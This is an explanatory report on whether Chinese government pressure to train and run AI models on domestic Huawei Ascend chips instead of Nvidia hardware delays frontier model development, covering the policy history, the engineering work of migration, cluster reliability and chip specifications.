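# Does forcing AI firms onto domestic chips slow them down? Delays, costs and the effect on frontier models

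## What does it mean to force an AI firm onto domestic chips?

A government forces an AI firm onto domestic chips when it uses its power over the firm to make it train or run models on domestically designed processors instead of the foreign ones it would otherwise have bought. It can do this through a published rule, by withholding import approval, or through a private request from a ministry, and each of these counts as a mandate. Nearly all the evidence comes from China. Since early 2025, Chinese officials have steered leading developers away from Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, and towards Huawei's Ascend line and other Chinese designs. Meanwhile, the United States has restricted which Nvidia chips Chinese firms can obtain. Several Chinese firms now report or expect delays to their models. It is harder to establish whether domestic chips are the cause, how much delay they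 add, and which of the two governments is responsible.

### What the chips do

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, and running one mostly means multiplying tables of those numbers together. An ordinary processor does only a few of these calculations at a time. Nvidia built its graphics processing units, or GPUs, to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, which takes thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, and the same layout turned out to suit neural networks. Besides fast arithmetic, the chip needs high-bandwidth memory stacked beside it to supply data quickly enough, and fast links to other chips, because a large model does not fit on one.

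Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, makes the heaviest demands. The model reads trillions of word fragments, called tokens, guesses each next one, and adjusts its numbers after every batch of guesses. Engineers estimate the work with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) used for each token, and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H200 chip peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten thousand of them running at 40% of that peak would finish the run in about 35 days. A run with ten times as many operations would occupy the same cluster for most of a year. Throughout, the chips work in step and exchange results after each batch, so one slow link or broken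 chip can hold up thousands of others.

Post-training needs less text than pre-training but is harder to organise. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the software shifts the model towards the better ones, so the cluster has to keep alternating between generating text and updating the model. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, is less demanding. It takes about 2 × N operations per token, a third of the training figure, and a small group of chips can answer a request without waiting for the rest of the data centre. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for inference, so a chip that is poorly suited to pre-training can still be useful for answering customers. A mandate limited to inference should therefore slow a developer much less than one that also covers training, and it might free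 some Nvidia chips for training.

Most firms came to depend on Nvidia's software as much as its hardware. Nvidia released its programming platform, CUDA, in 2007, and researchers built their tools on it. By the time ChatGPT set off the rush for chips in 2022, engineers had spent years tuning kernels for Nvidia's chips. Kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation on a particular chip. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, CANN, is newer and has far fewer users. Poe Zhao, founder of the publication Hello China Tech, told the news agency AFP that "training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and more engineering", in an explainer carried by China Money Network in November 2026.

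### From encouragement to orders, 2025

Beijing began with persuasion. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. Officials then encouraged the firm to use Huawei's Ascend chips, the Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people. Nobody has described a penalty for declining. According to the same report, the switch delayed DeepSeek's next model, and the firm went back to Nvidia chips for training.

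Chinese officials were firmer about the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to meet American export limits. Washington blocked its sale to China anyway in April 2025, then reversed course in July. In August, Chinese officials asked firms including Tencent and ByteDance to explain why they needed H20s when they could buy domestic chips. Reuters and Bloomberg both reported versions of this, again citing unnamed people. Firms with a good reason could still order the chips, but a company that has to justify a purchase to its regulator will probably buy less, even if the regulator never forbids it.

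That same month the South China Morning Post reported that publicly owned data centres across the country had to get more than half of their chips from domestic makers. A 2024 Shanghai city guideline had set the same share as a target for 2025, but no national text has been made public. Under such a quota, an operator can still keep its Nvidia chips for training and fill the rest of the data centre with domestic chips for inference.

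In September 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, told large internet companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, citing security weaknesses, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025). FDD is a Washington think-tank that favours tighter American controls. The order was broader than the quota because it applied to private companies and to purchases regardless of how they were funded. It too became public through the press rather than an official text.

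When people speak of China's ban, they usually mean guidance that Reuters reported on 5 November 2025, citing two sources. It required any new data centre with state money in it to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The guidance covered the H20 and the more powerful B200 and H200, which Chinese buyers could then get only through the grey market, according to eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* (2025). One project planned in a north-western province stopped before construction began.

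The guidance applies to data centres that take state money, and the consultancy Trivium China, in *How China's AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency*, reckons that the vast majority do. The exceptions are a small group of private companies that build their own data centres. This group matters a great deal for model development because it is likely to include the giants that train frontier models. FDD mistakenly calls the guidance a law. Beijing never published it, so, as Trivium China points out, officials can let foreign chips back in without repealing anything. FDD correctly notes that the guidance set no rules for data centres already in operation.

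Local governments also subsidised the switch, cutting power bills by up to half for some large data centres. They did so after tech groups complained about the cost of running Chinese chips, most of which use more electricity for the same work. Trivium China reports this, citing the Financial Times. The complaints are decent evidence that firms were switching under pressure, since a firm that had chosen Chinese chips because they were cheaper would have had little reason to complain about the cost.

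Sources disagree on how much all this reduced Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market. Nvidia put its share at 95% in 2022 and at zero by the autumn of 2025. Hutong Research, an independent advisory firm, puts it at 55% for 2025, according to the Straits Times overview *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The zero probably refers to new sales at one moment, and the 55% to the full year, which began with heavy buying of H20s. The 55% figure is the better guide to which chips Chinese developers had installed.

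Pressure continued into 2026. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cites market sources who said Beijing was directly pressing the big AI firms to use more domestic chips. A month earlier, Bloomberg had described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres, with domestic suppliers providing at least 80% of the core technology. The state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). The draft says little about what Alibaba or ByteDance may install in their own data centres.

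### The H200: Washington opens, Beijing holds back

Nvidia's H200 chip is the clearest example of a mandate, because for most of 2026 the US government was willing to let Chinese firms have it, while the Chinese government was mostly unwilling. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US still bars, but Chinese alternatives had not yet matched it for training.

President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow chip sales to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% cut for the US Treasury, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. By May about ten Chinese firms had clearance. Licence records from a House committee show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December and May. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI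 Chips for China* (2026), so they record US approvals rather than deliveries. In May Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that H200s had not yet brought in any revenue from China and that she did not know whether Beijing would allow any into the country.

Beijing slightly eased its limits on buying Nvidia chips in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) gives a possible total of under 200,000, citing a report in the technology publication The Information that relied on two unnamed people. Officials wanted firms to use the H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference. That division matches the technical one almost exactly, which suggests that the planners knew domestic chips held firms back most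 in training. Analysts who spoke to Feng for *Game-changer?* (2026) also saw the move as temporary relief for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the aim.

By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington had cleared each of them to buy. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that every purchase needed its own approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. It also reports that regulators directed buyers to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which lacks the power supply to run the chips. On the arithmetic above, a cluster of 10,000 H200s could finish a mid-sized pre-training run in five weeks, but it could not support a frontier programme alone.

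About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people cited in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On the mainland, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase shows that the restriction was binding, because the price would have had little reason to rise if Chinese firms had been content with domestic chips. But it does not measure the mandate's cost, since rising demand for computing of every kind must account for part of it.

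Beijing's pressure on firms does not amount to a general ban on Nvidia. Officials were more lenient about a weaker product, the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation graphics card that complies with American rules. In September the industry ministry asked firms how many of the cards they wanted and what for, and told some that it meant to approve the purchases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), which cites The Information. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them, worth over $35 billion at list price. Smaller companies followed, including Weimob, which sells marketing software and plans a cluster of roughly 5,000, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

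The position shifted again in mid-November, when Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason. The same week, a new American rule restricted Chinese firms' access to Nvidia computing abroad. By 2 December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), another Reuters story, cites four people who attributed the change to Washington, not to a new order from Beijing.

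No reported Chinese measure stops a firm from training abroad. Chinese developers have rented Nvidia machines in South-East Asia for years, and Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the computing power available to them. The instruction to leave H200s in Hong Kong also suggests that regulators cared more about reserving the mainland market for Chinese chipmakers than about which chips firms used to train their models. A firm with money and a foreign subsidiary could obey every known Chinese rule and still train its best model on Nvidia hardware, at least until the American rule of November.

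No government other than China's appears to have put comparable pressure on its leading developers. South Korea subsidises its own AI chip start-ups but has bought Nvidia GPUs in very large numbers for its national AI programme. European governments talk about technological sovereignty but have no domestic training chip to mandate. American developers already use domestic designs, so the question hardly arises for them. The evidence therefore comes from one country, whose developers have also faced export controls since 2022.

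### Telling a mandate from an export control

Both policies push a Chinese firm towards Huawei, and they may feel the same to the firm. They differ in which government would have to change its policy for the firm to get foreign chips. For Blackwell chips it is Washington, and Beijing's attitude hardly matters. For the H200s held in Hong Kong in the autumn of 2026 it was mainly Beijing, although American licence conditions had also complicated shipments. For the H20 it changed within one summer. Nobody outside Nvidia and the two governments can say with confidence which government it is for licensed H200s after 17 November.

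The effect of Beijing's mandate has to be measured against what Chinese developers would have had without it. In 2026, a Chinese developer would have had more H200s and the same rented capacity abroad, but not the newest Nvidia machines that its American rivals use. Comparing a model trained on Ascend chips with one trained on an unlimited supply of Blackwells therefore wrongly attributes the effect of US export controls to Beijing's mandate.

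### Three ways to be late

Reports of "delays" use the word in at least three senses, and the evidence for each is of a different quality.

A firm is delayed against a stated schedule when it misses a date it gave to the public or to its staff. Reuters reported in late November 2026 that Z.AI, a Beijing start-up, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. This kind of delay is the easiest to check when the date is public. Often the date is not public, and whether the firm is late depends on an insider's account of the plan. Firms also set optimistic dates and miss them for reasons unrelated to chips.

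One measure of delay compares the gap between a firm's models with its usual release interval. Moonshot AI, another start-up, warned that losing overseas computing could stretch its major release cycle from six months to more than a year. That was a forecast, and a firm lobbying for relief has some reason to be pessimistic. A developer can also make its releases look regular by putting out a minor update.

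Delay against a counterfactual asks when the same firm would have finished the same model if it had been free to use the foreign chips. Tencent's warning belongs here: it said that reduced access to advanced computing could lengthen the time it takes to build a future generation of its Hunyuan model. This is the sense that bears on whether a mandate slows development, and it is the only one that nobody can observe directly. A simple formula shows what an estimate has to contain:

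T = S + C / (n × p × u)

T is the time to a finished training run, and S is the time engineers spend getting the software to work on the chip. C is the amount of arithmetic given by the earlier rule of thumb, n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. The counterfactual delay is T on domestic chips minus T on the foreign chips the firm could otherwise have had. If a domestic cluster delivers half the effective speed of the 10,000 H200s in the earlier example, the run takes 70 days instead of 35, plus any extra months of software work.

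A firm can be delayed in one of these senses but not in another. If it planned for slow chips from the start, it may meet every date it announced and still finish months later than it could have. A firm may also miss its date badly because an experiment failed, even though the hardware caused no delay. None of the three senses covers a developer that responds to a shortage of computing power by shrinking C. It can train a smaller model, or train it on less data, and release it on time. The model will then be less capable than it would otherwise have been, which release dates alone won't show.

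## Why does moving training to a different chip take time?

The S in that formula is the time engineers spend getting the software to work, which can range from a few weeks to more than half a year. A lab that changes chips has to move its whole training stack: the model's code, the kernels beneath it, the software that passes data between chips, and the tools that restart a run after a failure. Engineers work roughly in the order below, but they often have to return to earlier steps because a fault in one kernel may not show up until thousands of chips are running it.

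### Replacing the kernels

Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that hands each operation to the chip maker's own software. On Nvidia chips, that software is CUDA, along with Nvidia's libraries for matrix arithmetic and communication. On Ascend chips, it is CANN, which has its own runtime, operator library, compiler and communication library. An adapter, torch_npu, maps PyTorch's operations onto CANN's kernels. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) notes that CANN covers fewer operations and features than CUDA, and that the newer ones are more fragile.

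For ordinary code, an adapter handles nearly all of the move to a different chip. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image model trained entirely on Ascend chips. Its developers added one import line that redirects every CUDA call to the Ascend runtime, so they did not have to rewrite those calls in the model files.

Hand-written kernels are harder to move. Fast models depend on fused kernels, which carry out several operations in one pass so that intermediate results don't have to go out to memory and back. The Lumina team had a fused kernel for its mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. Because the kernel was in Triton, a language for GPU kernels, they rebuilt it around an Ascend routine for grouped matrix multiplication. They also ran short of memory on each chip and had to rework how the program stored intermediate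 values. But the Ascend routine had an advantage for inference, because it loaded the trained weights directly, while their GPU version needed a conversion step and a second copy of the experts.

If nobody has written a fast kernel for an operation, the program may run slowly, as a series of small separate steps, or it may crash. Few people outside Huawei know CANN well enough to write the missing kernel. The Financial Times reported in *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia* (2025) that porting training code to CANN was extremely slow and often required a lot of help from Huawei's engineers.

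### Rebuilding the traffic between chips

Huawei's Ascend chips exchange partial results over the company's own network. That network has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVLink and weaker support in mainstream frameworks, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A way of exchanging data that works well on Nvidia's machines can therefore leave Ascend chips idle while they wait for data.

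China Telecom and Huawei had to redesign how tokens move between chips when they trained TeleChat3, a family of mixture-of-experts models with up to a trillion parameters. In the obvious design, every chip sends tokens directly to the chips that hold the right experts, and the software treats slow links between machines like fast links inside one. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each machine first gathers a complete set of the data, then discards what its own experts don't need, and finally distributes the rest among its chips. This raised training throughput by about 15%. The team then split the data into streams, so that one stream could travel while the chips were computing on another.

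The engineers also had to choose a layout, which meant deciding how to divide the data, the layers, the individual matrices and the experts among the chips. Each choice affects the others because it changes memory use and the traffic between chips. Every candidate needed a half-hour trial to see whether it fitted in memory, and the promising ones needed an hour each on thousands of chips. The engineers often had the cluster for only four hours at a time, so tuning one model on one cluster took about seven days. Liu and colleagues cut this to half a day with a tool that estimates how layouts will perform before testing them. Its layout was only about 0.3% faster than the experts' best, so the tool mainly saved tuning time. A team arriving from Nvidia can't simply keep its old layout, because the memory and the links are different. A new model size also means another search.

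### Making the numbers agree

Once the program runs on the new chip, engineers have to check that it computes correctly. They track the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's guesses are, and compare its curves on the old and new chips. The two curves never match exactly. Chips store most of the numbers in 16 bits and round as they go, so adding the same figures in a different order gives a slightly different total. Exact repeatability is hard to get even without changing chips. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees it only for one release on one platform. Engineers therefore have to judge whether a small gap between the curves is harmless rounding or an early sign of a bug.

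Liu and colleagues first checked each operation against a more precise calculation on an ordinary processor, allowing a larger error for operations that add up more numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, the tolerance was 0.004 for fewer than 2,000 additions and 0.2 for 200,000. For the whole model, their method is to start with a tiny version on a single chip, confirm that the loss agrees, and then add chips and parameters until the disagreement returns.

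In one reported case, from a project on thousands of chips, the initial loss matched on both platforms, which ruled out the forward calculation as the source of the problem, but the updates to the model differed. The team compared saved intermediate values and traced the difference to weight decay, a slight shrinking of the model's numbers at each update, which one framework applied inconsistently. They found the error before the official launch; otherwise the full run would have used the wrong update rule.

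Checking operations one at a time would not have caught that fault. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a similar problem with Ant Group's Ling models. After a move between platforms, the loss diverged even though the basic operations matched, and the developers had to align the surrounding frameworks too. By October 2025, they had brought the average difference in loss between Nvidia's Hopper chips and other chips to within one-thousandth, which they judged too small to matter, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

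Reinforcement learning tolerates less error, because one program generates the model's attempts and another trains on them. Each update depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the two programs give to the same token. If they round differently, the ratio drifts and the training can collapse. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute ran into this problem while post-training a DeepSeek model on Ascend 910C chips. A search across 64 chips found two small mismatches, one in how a function clipped large values and the other in the precision of a term that helps choose the experts. Repairs like these are small, and most of the time goes into finding which of the many operations need them.

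### Tuning for speed

A program that runs correctly on a new chip can still be several times slower than it was on the old one. *TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown for small training programs moved from Nvidia's H100 to Huawei's Ascend 910C. One program, which trains a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight chips, took 128 seconds on the H100s and 563 seconds on the 910Cs, or 4.4 times as long.

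The chips explain only part of the slowdown. The 910C has about 76% of the H100's peak speed, which alone would make the run 1.3 times as long. The largest part comes from running without PyTorch's automatic compiler, which merges small operations into bigger ones. With the compiler switched off, the H100s needed 338 seconds, 2.6 times as long as with it on. On Ascend, the available compiler failed to produce a version that ran from start to finish. Everything else accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.3.

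Chen and colleagues got similar results in other tests. Four other programs took 2.8 times as long on average in their first working Ascend versions, and 27 versions of the language-model program took 4.0 times as long. The higher figure probably overstates the problem for a typical lab, because those 27 versions come from a public speed contest where people had put a lot of effort into the Nvidia code. None of the programs used more than eight chips, so the figures also leave out problems that arise between machines.

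On large clusters, some of the lost speed comes from causes other than kernels. Ascend chips save power by lowering their clock speed when short operations make them appear idle. Mixture-of-experts training includes many very short operations, so the chips kept slowing down during TeleChat3's training. Liu and colleagues changed the threshold in the firmware, which raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 chips. Moving background tasks off the processor cores that feed the chips added another 10–15% in large configurations. Huawei staff co-wrote the paper, and a customer without their help might have mistaken the slow speed for the chip's natural limit.

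Tuning takes weeks on any hardware. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) followed DeepSeek's V4 model on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei machines after its release and report a hundredfold gain in inference performance within 26 days. Speeds measured in the first days on a new platform are therefore a poor guide to its eventual speed.

### Ten thousand chips

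The chips work in step, so one failure stops the whole run. If each chip fails once every M hours on average, a cluster of N chips stops on average every M/N hours.

Meta's pre-training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, a mature platform, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days (cited in *MoFa*, 2025), or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would stop every five hours. Failures were more frequent on a younger platform, a new accelerator that Microsoft Research used to train a model but doesn't name. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that jobs on more than 1,440 of these chips at first ran for a median of 2.67 hours before failing, or roughly one failure per 4,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would stop every 24 minutes.

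Engineers limit the damage with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's state. A failure wipes out the work done since the last checkpoint, on average half an interval, and then the restart takes time too. Saving more often reduces the lost work, but each save costs time. If a save takes δ minutes and the cluster stops every F minutes, the best interval τ is roughly √(2δF). With a restart time of R minutes, the share of time that goes into useful training is

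(F − δF/τ − τ/2) / (F + R)

If each save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is about 25 minutes for the mature cluster and seven for the young one. The table applies this to the earlier example, a run that would take 10,000 chips 35 days without interruptions. It uses two restart times, 2.5 hours and ten minutes, which are roughly what the Microsoft team had before and after it automated recovery.

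| Each chip fails once in | The cluster stops every | Length of run with 10-minute restarts | Length of run with 2.5-hour restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 hours | 5 hours | 39 days | 57 days |
| 4,000 hours | 24 minutes | 70 days | 357 days |

A sensible lab would spend some months repairing the cluster before starting a run that would take 357 days, so poor reliability delays the start of a run as well as lengthening it. Neither row describes Ascend. Liu and colleagues trained on as many as 8,192 Ascend chips but give no failure rate, so outsiders can't tell where Huawei's clusters fall between the two.

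Most of the time in a restart goes to steps other than loading the checkpoint. In the runs behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), loading took only 11.8% of the time between a failure and the next completed step. The software also has to notice the failure and reconnect all the chips, which can take 1,000 seconds on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). On a young platform, noticing the failure is the harder part. The Microsoft engineers saw faults with no error code and jobs that hung without a message, sometimes for more than half an hour. Nvidia users have this problem too. The Beam engineers traced some of their silent hangs to a bug in Nvidia's communication library.

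### A field study of inference

Yu's July 2026 study gives the most detailed public list of problems with Ascend chips, though it covers running models rather than training them. Yu, a researcher in Shenzhen, set up two jobs on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips, both using versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the first, the model graded answers from twenty other language models, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. In the second, a version with an image encoder answered questions about pictures from two benchmarks.

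Neither job would run at first. Yu had to apply twelve patches to the plug-in that connects Ascend chips to vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, and sorted the problems into eight classes. Many came from combining features. For example, the plug-in could split a model into successive stages and could handle images, but nobody seems to have tested the two together on this kind of model. One fault silently corrupted the output whenever the model ran in two stages. Another caused no visible problem at start-up but crashed the program at the first real request.

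Even after the patches, the chips sometimes raised memory-address errors under load and crashed the process. Yu couldn't trace the errors from their codes and settled for a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Throughput in the grading job peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell beyond that. Both jobs eventually worked, though, and the image model matched or beat its reference scores.

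Yu acknowledges that the study covers one machine, one line of software versions and two workloads chosen to stress the weakest parts of the system, and that its speed measurements are too coarse to serve as benchmarks. The most important limit for judging delays to model development is that the study didn't test training. Training adds the backward calculation, weight updates and traffic between machines, so more can go wrong. But it also runs on different software, so the twelve patches for inference can't be used to estimate how many training would need. Training probably also runs into features that work alone but fail together, since a large training run combines many features.

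### How long the whole move takes

Estimates for the complete job are rough. The South China Morning Post reported in August 2026 that one researcher thought a move to Ascend could add at least 50% to a project's time and expense, a figure repeated in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). On that estimate, a six-month project would take at least nine months. This is one person's judgement, and it is unclear whether the increase applies only to the first project or to every later one too. If it applies to all of them, the move would slow every later model instead of delaying just one. Most of the work described above is needed only once, since a lab can reuse its kernels and recovery tools, but a new design needs some new kernels and another round of checks.

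According to the same article, moving an open model that many people have already ported might take a few developers several extra weeks, while a difficult migration might occupy about ten engineers for more than half a year. A lab moving its own unreleased design has the source code but can't reuse anyone else's port, so I expect its migration to be closer to the difficult case.

An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told the Financial Times in 2025 that switching to Huawei would cause about three months of disruption. TweakTown's *China prepares for its AI future without NVIDIA* presented this as a general expectation, but it was one executive's estimate. Three months is half of a six-month project, so the two guesses are compatible.

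Ten engineers for half a year is five person-years, which a company that spends billions on chips can easily afford. How much this work delays a model depends on whether the model has to wait for it. A firm with a working Nvidia cluster can train its next model there while a small team prepares the Ascend version, and may lose almost no time. According to the Financial Times, most Chinese companies were planning something close to this in 2025, with training on the Nvidia chips they already had and inference on local ones. A firm with no spare Nvidia capacity, or one that officials are pressing to switch at once, has to wait out all of S.

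### Tools that shorten the work

Part of this work is getting faster because firms can reuse code that another firm has already ported. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of tools it had already published for Nvidia chips, matching them one for one. The most important is TileLang, a language for writing kernels that is simpler than CUDA and hides much of the chip-specific detail. DeepSeek wrote most of the operators for training its V4 models in TileLang. It now says that every TileLang operator in its training has a fast Ascend counterpart, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*. Other packages in the release handle matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. Another lab could use these tools to skip much of the first two steps, provided its model resembles DeepSeek's.

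DeepSeek also says that the components come close to the hardware's limits in several key tests. This is the developer's own assessment, and Huawei's engineers helped with the tuning. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's ecosystem already mature. Yet they expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's stack in 2028, or perhaps 2027, which implies that it was not doing so in October 2026. In early December DeepSeek also released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips for its customers (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). This may make some of Yu's twelve patches unnecessary, but it helps little with training.

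FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is an open-source software layer between models and many makes of chip. China needs such a layer because Huawei, Cambricon and other chipmakers each have their own software, and a model adapted for one company's chips does not run on another's. FlagOS supports 35 chips from 21 makers and can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day, according to Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Getting a model to run on a chip is a much smaller task than training one efficiently. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, from the same newspaper, cautions that same-day adaptation is not plug-and-play and that each chip still needs its own optimisation. An analyst quoted in that article said the benefit was for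 inference.

AI coding tools may save more time than either. Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters in early 2026, in a story carried by The Standard, that they were cutting the time needed to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks". He was talking about chips in general, but Chen and colleagues tested an AI agent on Ascend. They gave it up to 18 hours with each of the 27 language-model programs, and the average gap to the H100 fell from 4.0 times to 2.0 times. On the four other programs, eight hours reduced the gap from 2.8 times to 1.5 times. A human specialist might need weeks for the same work, so Bajarin's estimate looks reasonable for this step.

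The agents did best when they could see how Nvidia's compiler had reorganised the same program. On the 563-second example, a general coding agent cut the time to 419 seconds in 12 hours, and an agent that could see the compiler's version cut it to 283. A lab with no Nvidia chips would find it harder to produce that information. Agents also make many mistakes. In the Shenzhen institute's experiments with agent-written Ascend kernels, only 49% of candidates passed the correctness checks, even after an improved training method raised the share from 39%. Both sets of results concern single kernels or small programs, so they don't show that an agent can find a fault that appears only when 8,000 chips run together.

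### Switches that no government forced

American developers change chips too. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia GPUs for Claude. Both have stayed at the frontier, so leaving CUDA does not by itself make a lab fall behind. But both are unusually well equipped to switch. Google has developed its chips and models together for about a decade, and Anthropic can get help from engineers at two of the world's largest cloud companies. Neither has said much publicly about how long its ports took.

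Microsoft's account is more useful here, because the platform was new and no mandate was involved. The cluster went into service in April 2025. At first there were 5.5 disruptions a day across more than 1,600 chips, and a faulty machine took 116 hours on average to return to service. By July a job on 2,048 chips had run for over 79 hours without interruption, and the repair time eventually fell to 12 hours. Making the cluster dependable therefore took about three months, even for a team with Microsoft's resources. Their 200-billion-parameter model then trained for 75 days with one episode of instability.

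Their list of faults helps separate delays caused by the new platform from those that can occur in any training run. An error in the chip maker's attention kernel was clearly a platform fault, and it took four days to diagnose. Two other failures took 11 and 14 days to diagnose, and the longer one also wasted 15 days of training. Both came from the team's own choices, such as how it set the model's starting values, and could have happened on Nvidia chips. But the new platform made them slower to find, because the engineers couldn't rule out the hardware. Mature platforms need reliability work too. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that a service for pinpointing faulty parts made failures 3.3 times rarer on Nvidia's own cluster.

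Any lab that changes chips has to rewrite kernels, match loss curves and find a new layout, whether it is moving to a TPU or an Ascend. Undocumented faults, missing compilers and week-long repairs are problems of a young platform, and they should become less common as more people use it. A mandate can make the move even harder by limiting the lab's choice of when to switch. Microsoft could wait until its cluster was dependable before starting a long run on it, and Anthropic can leave a model on Nvidia chips if a port is late. A firm under official pressure may have to begin before the platform is ready, as DeepSeek seems to have done in 2025. It had unstable performance and slow connections between its Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*.

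## How much computing power does a firm lose on Chinese chips?

Once the software works, the length of a training run depends on how fast the cluster does arithmetic. A Chinese cluster can fall short because each chip is slower, because the chips spend more time idle, or because the firm can't buy enough of them. The loss depends heavily on which Nvidia chip the firm would otherwise have had. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C is about a fifth slower than an H200, which Beijing has mostly kept out, and about two-thirds slower than the Blackwell chips that Washington bars. The 910C is several times faster than the H20, the weakened chip that Chinese officials discouraged in 2025.

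### The chips compared

The table gives peak speeds in petaFLOPS, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so each has a higher peak for 8-bit arithmetic than for 16-bit, the standard format for training. The Nvidia rows use Nvidia's own specifications. The 910C figure comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which gives 300 petaFLOPS for a system of 384 chips, or 0.78 each. Most of the other Huawei figures come from Epoch AI.

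| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2.5 | about 5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 | 1.5 (integers only) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | about 0.5, if half the 8-bit speed | 1.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | about 0.5, if half the 8-bit speed | 1.0 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

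The H20 has high memory bandwidth but very low arithmetic speed, which made it good for inference and poor for training. A firm that switched from H20s to 910Cs in 2025 therefore gained peak training speed, so any delay must have come from the software, the network or the supply of chips. A firm that gives up H200s loses on every measure in the table.

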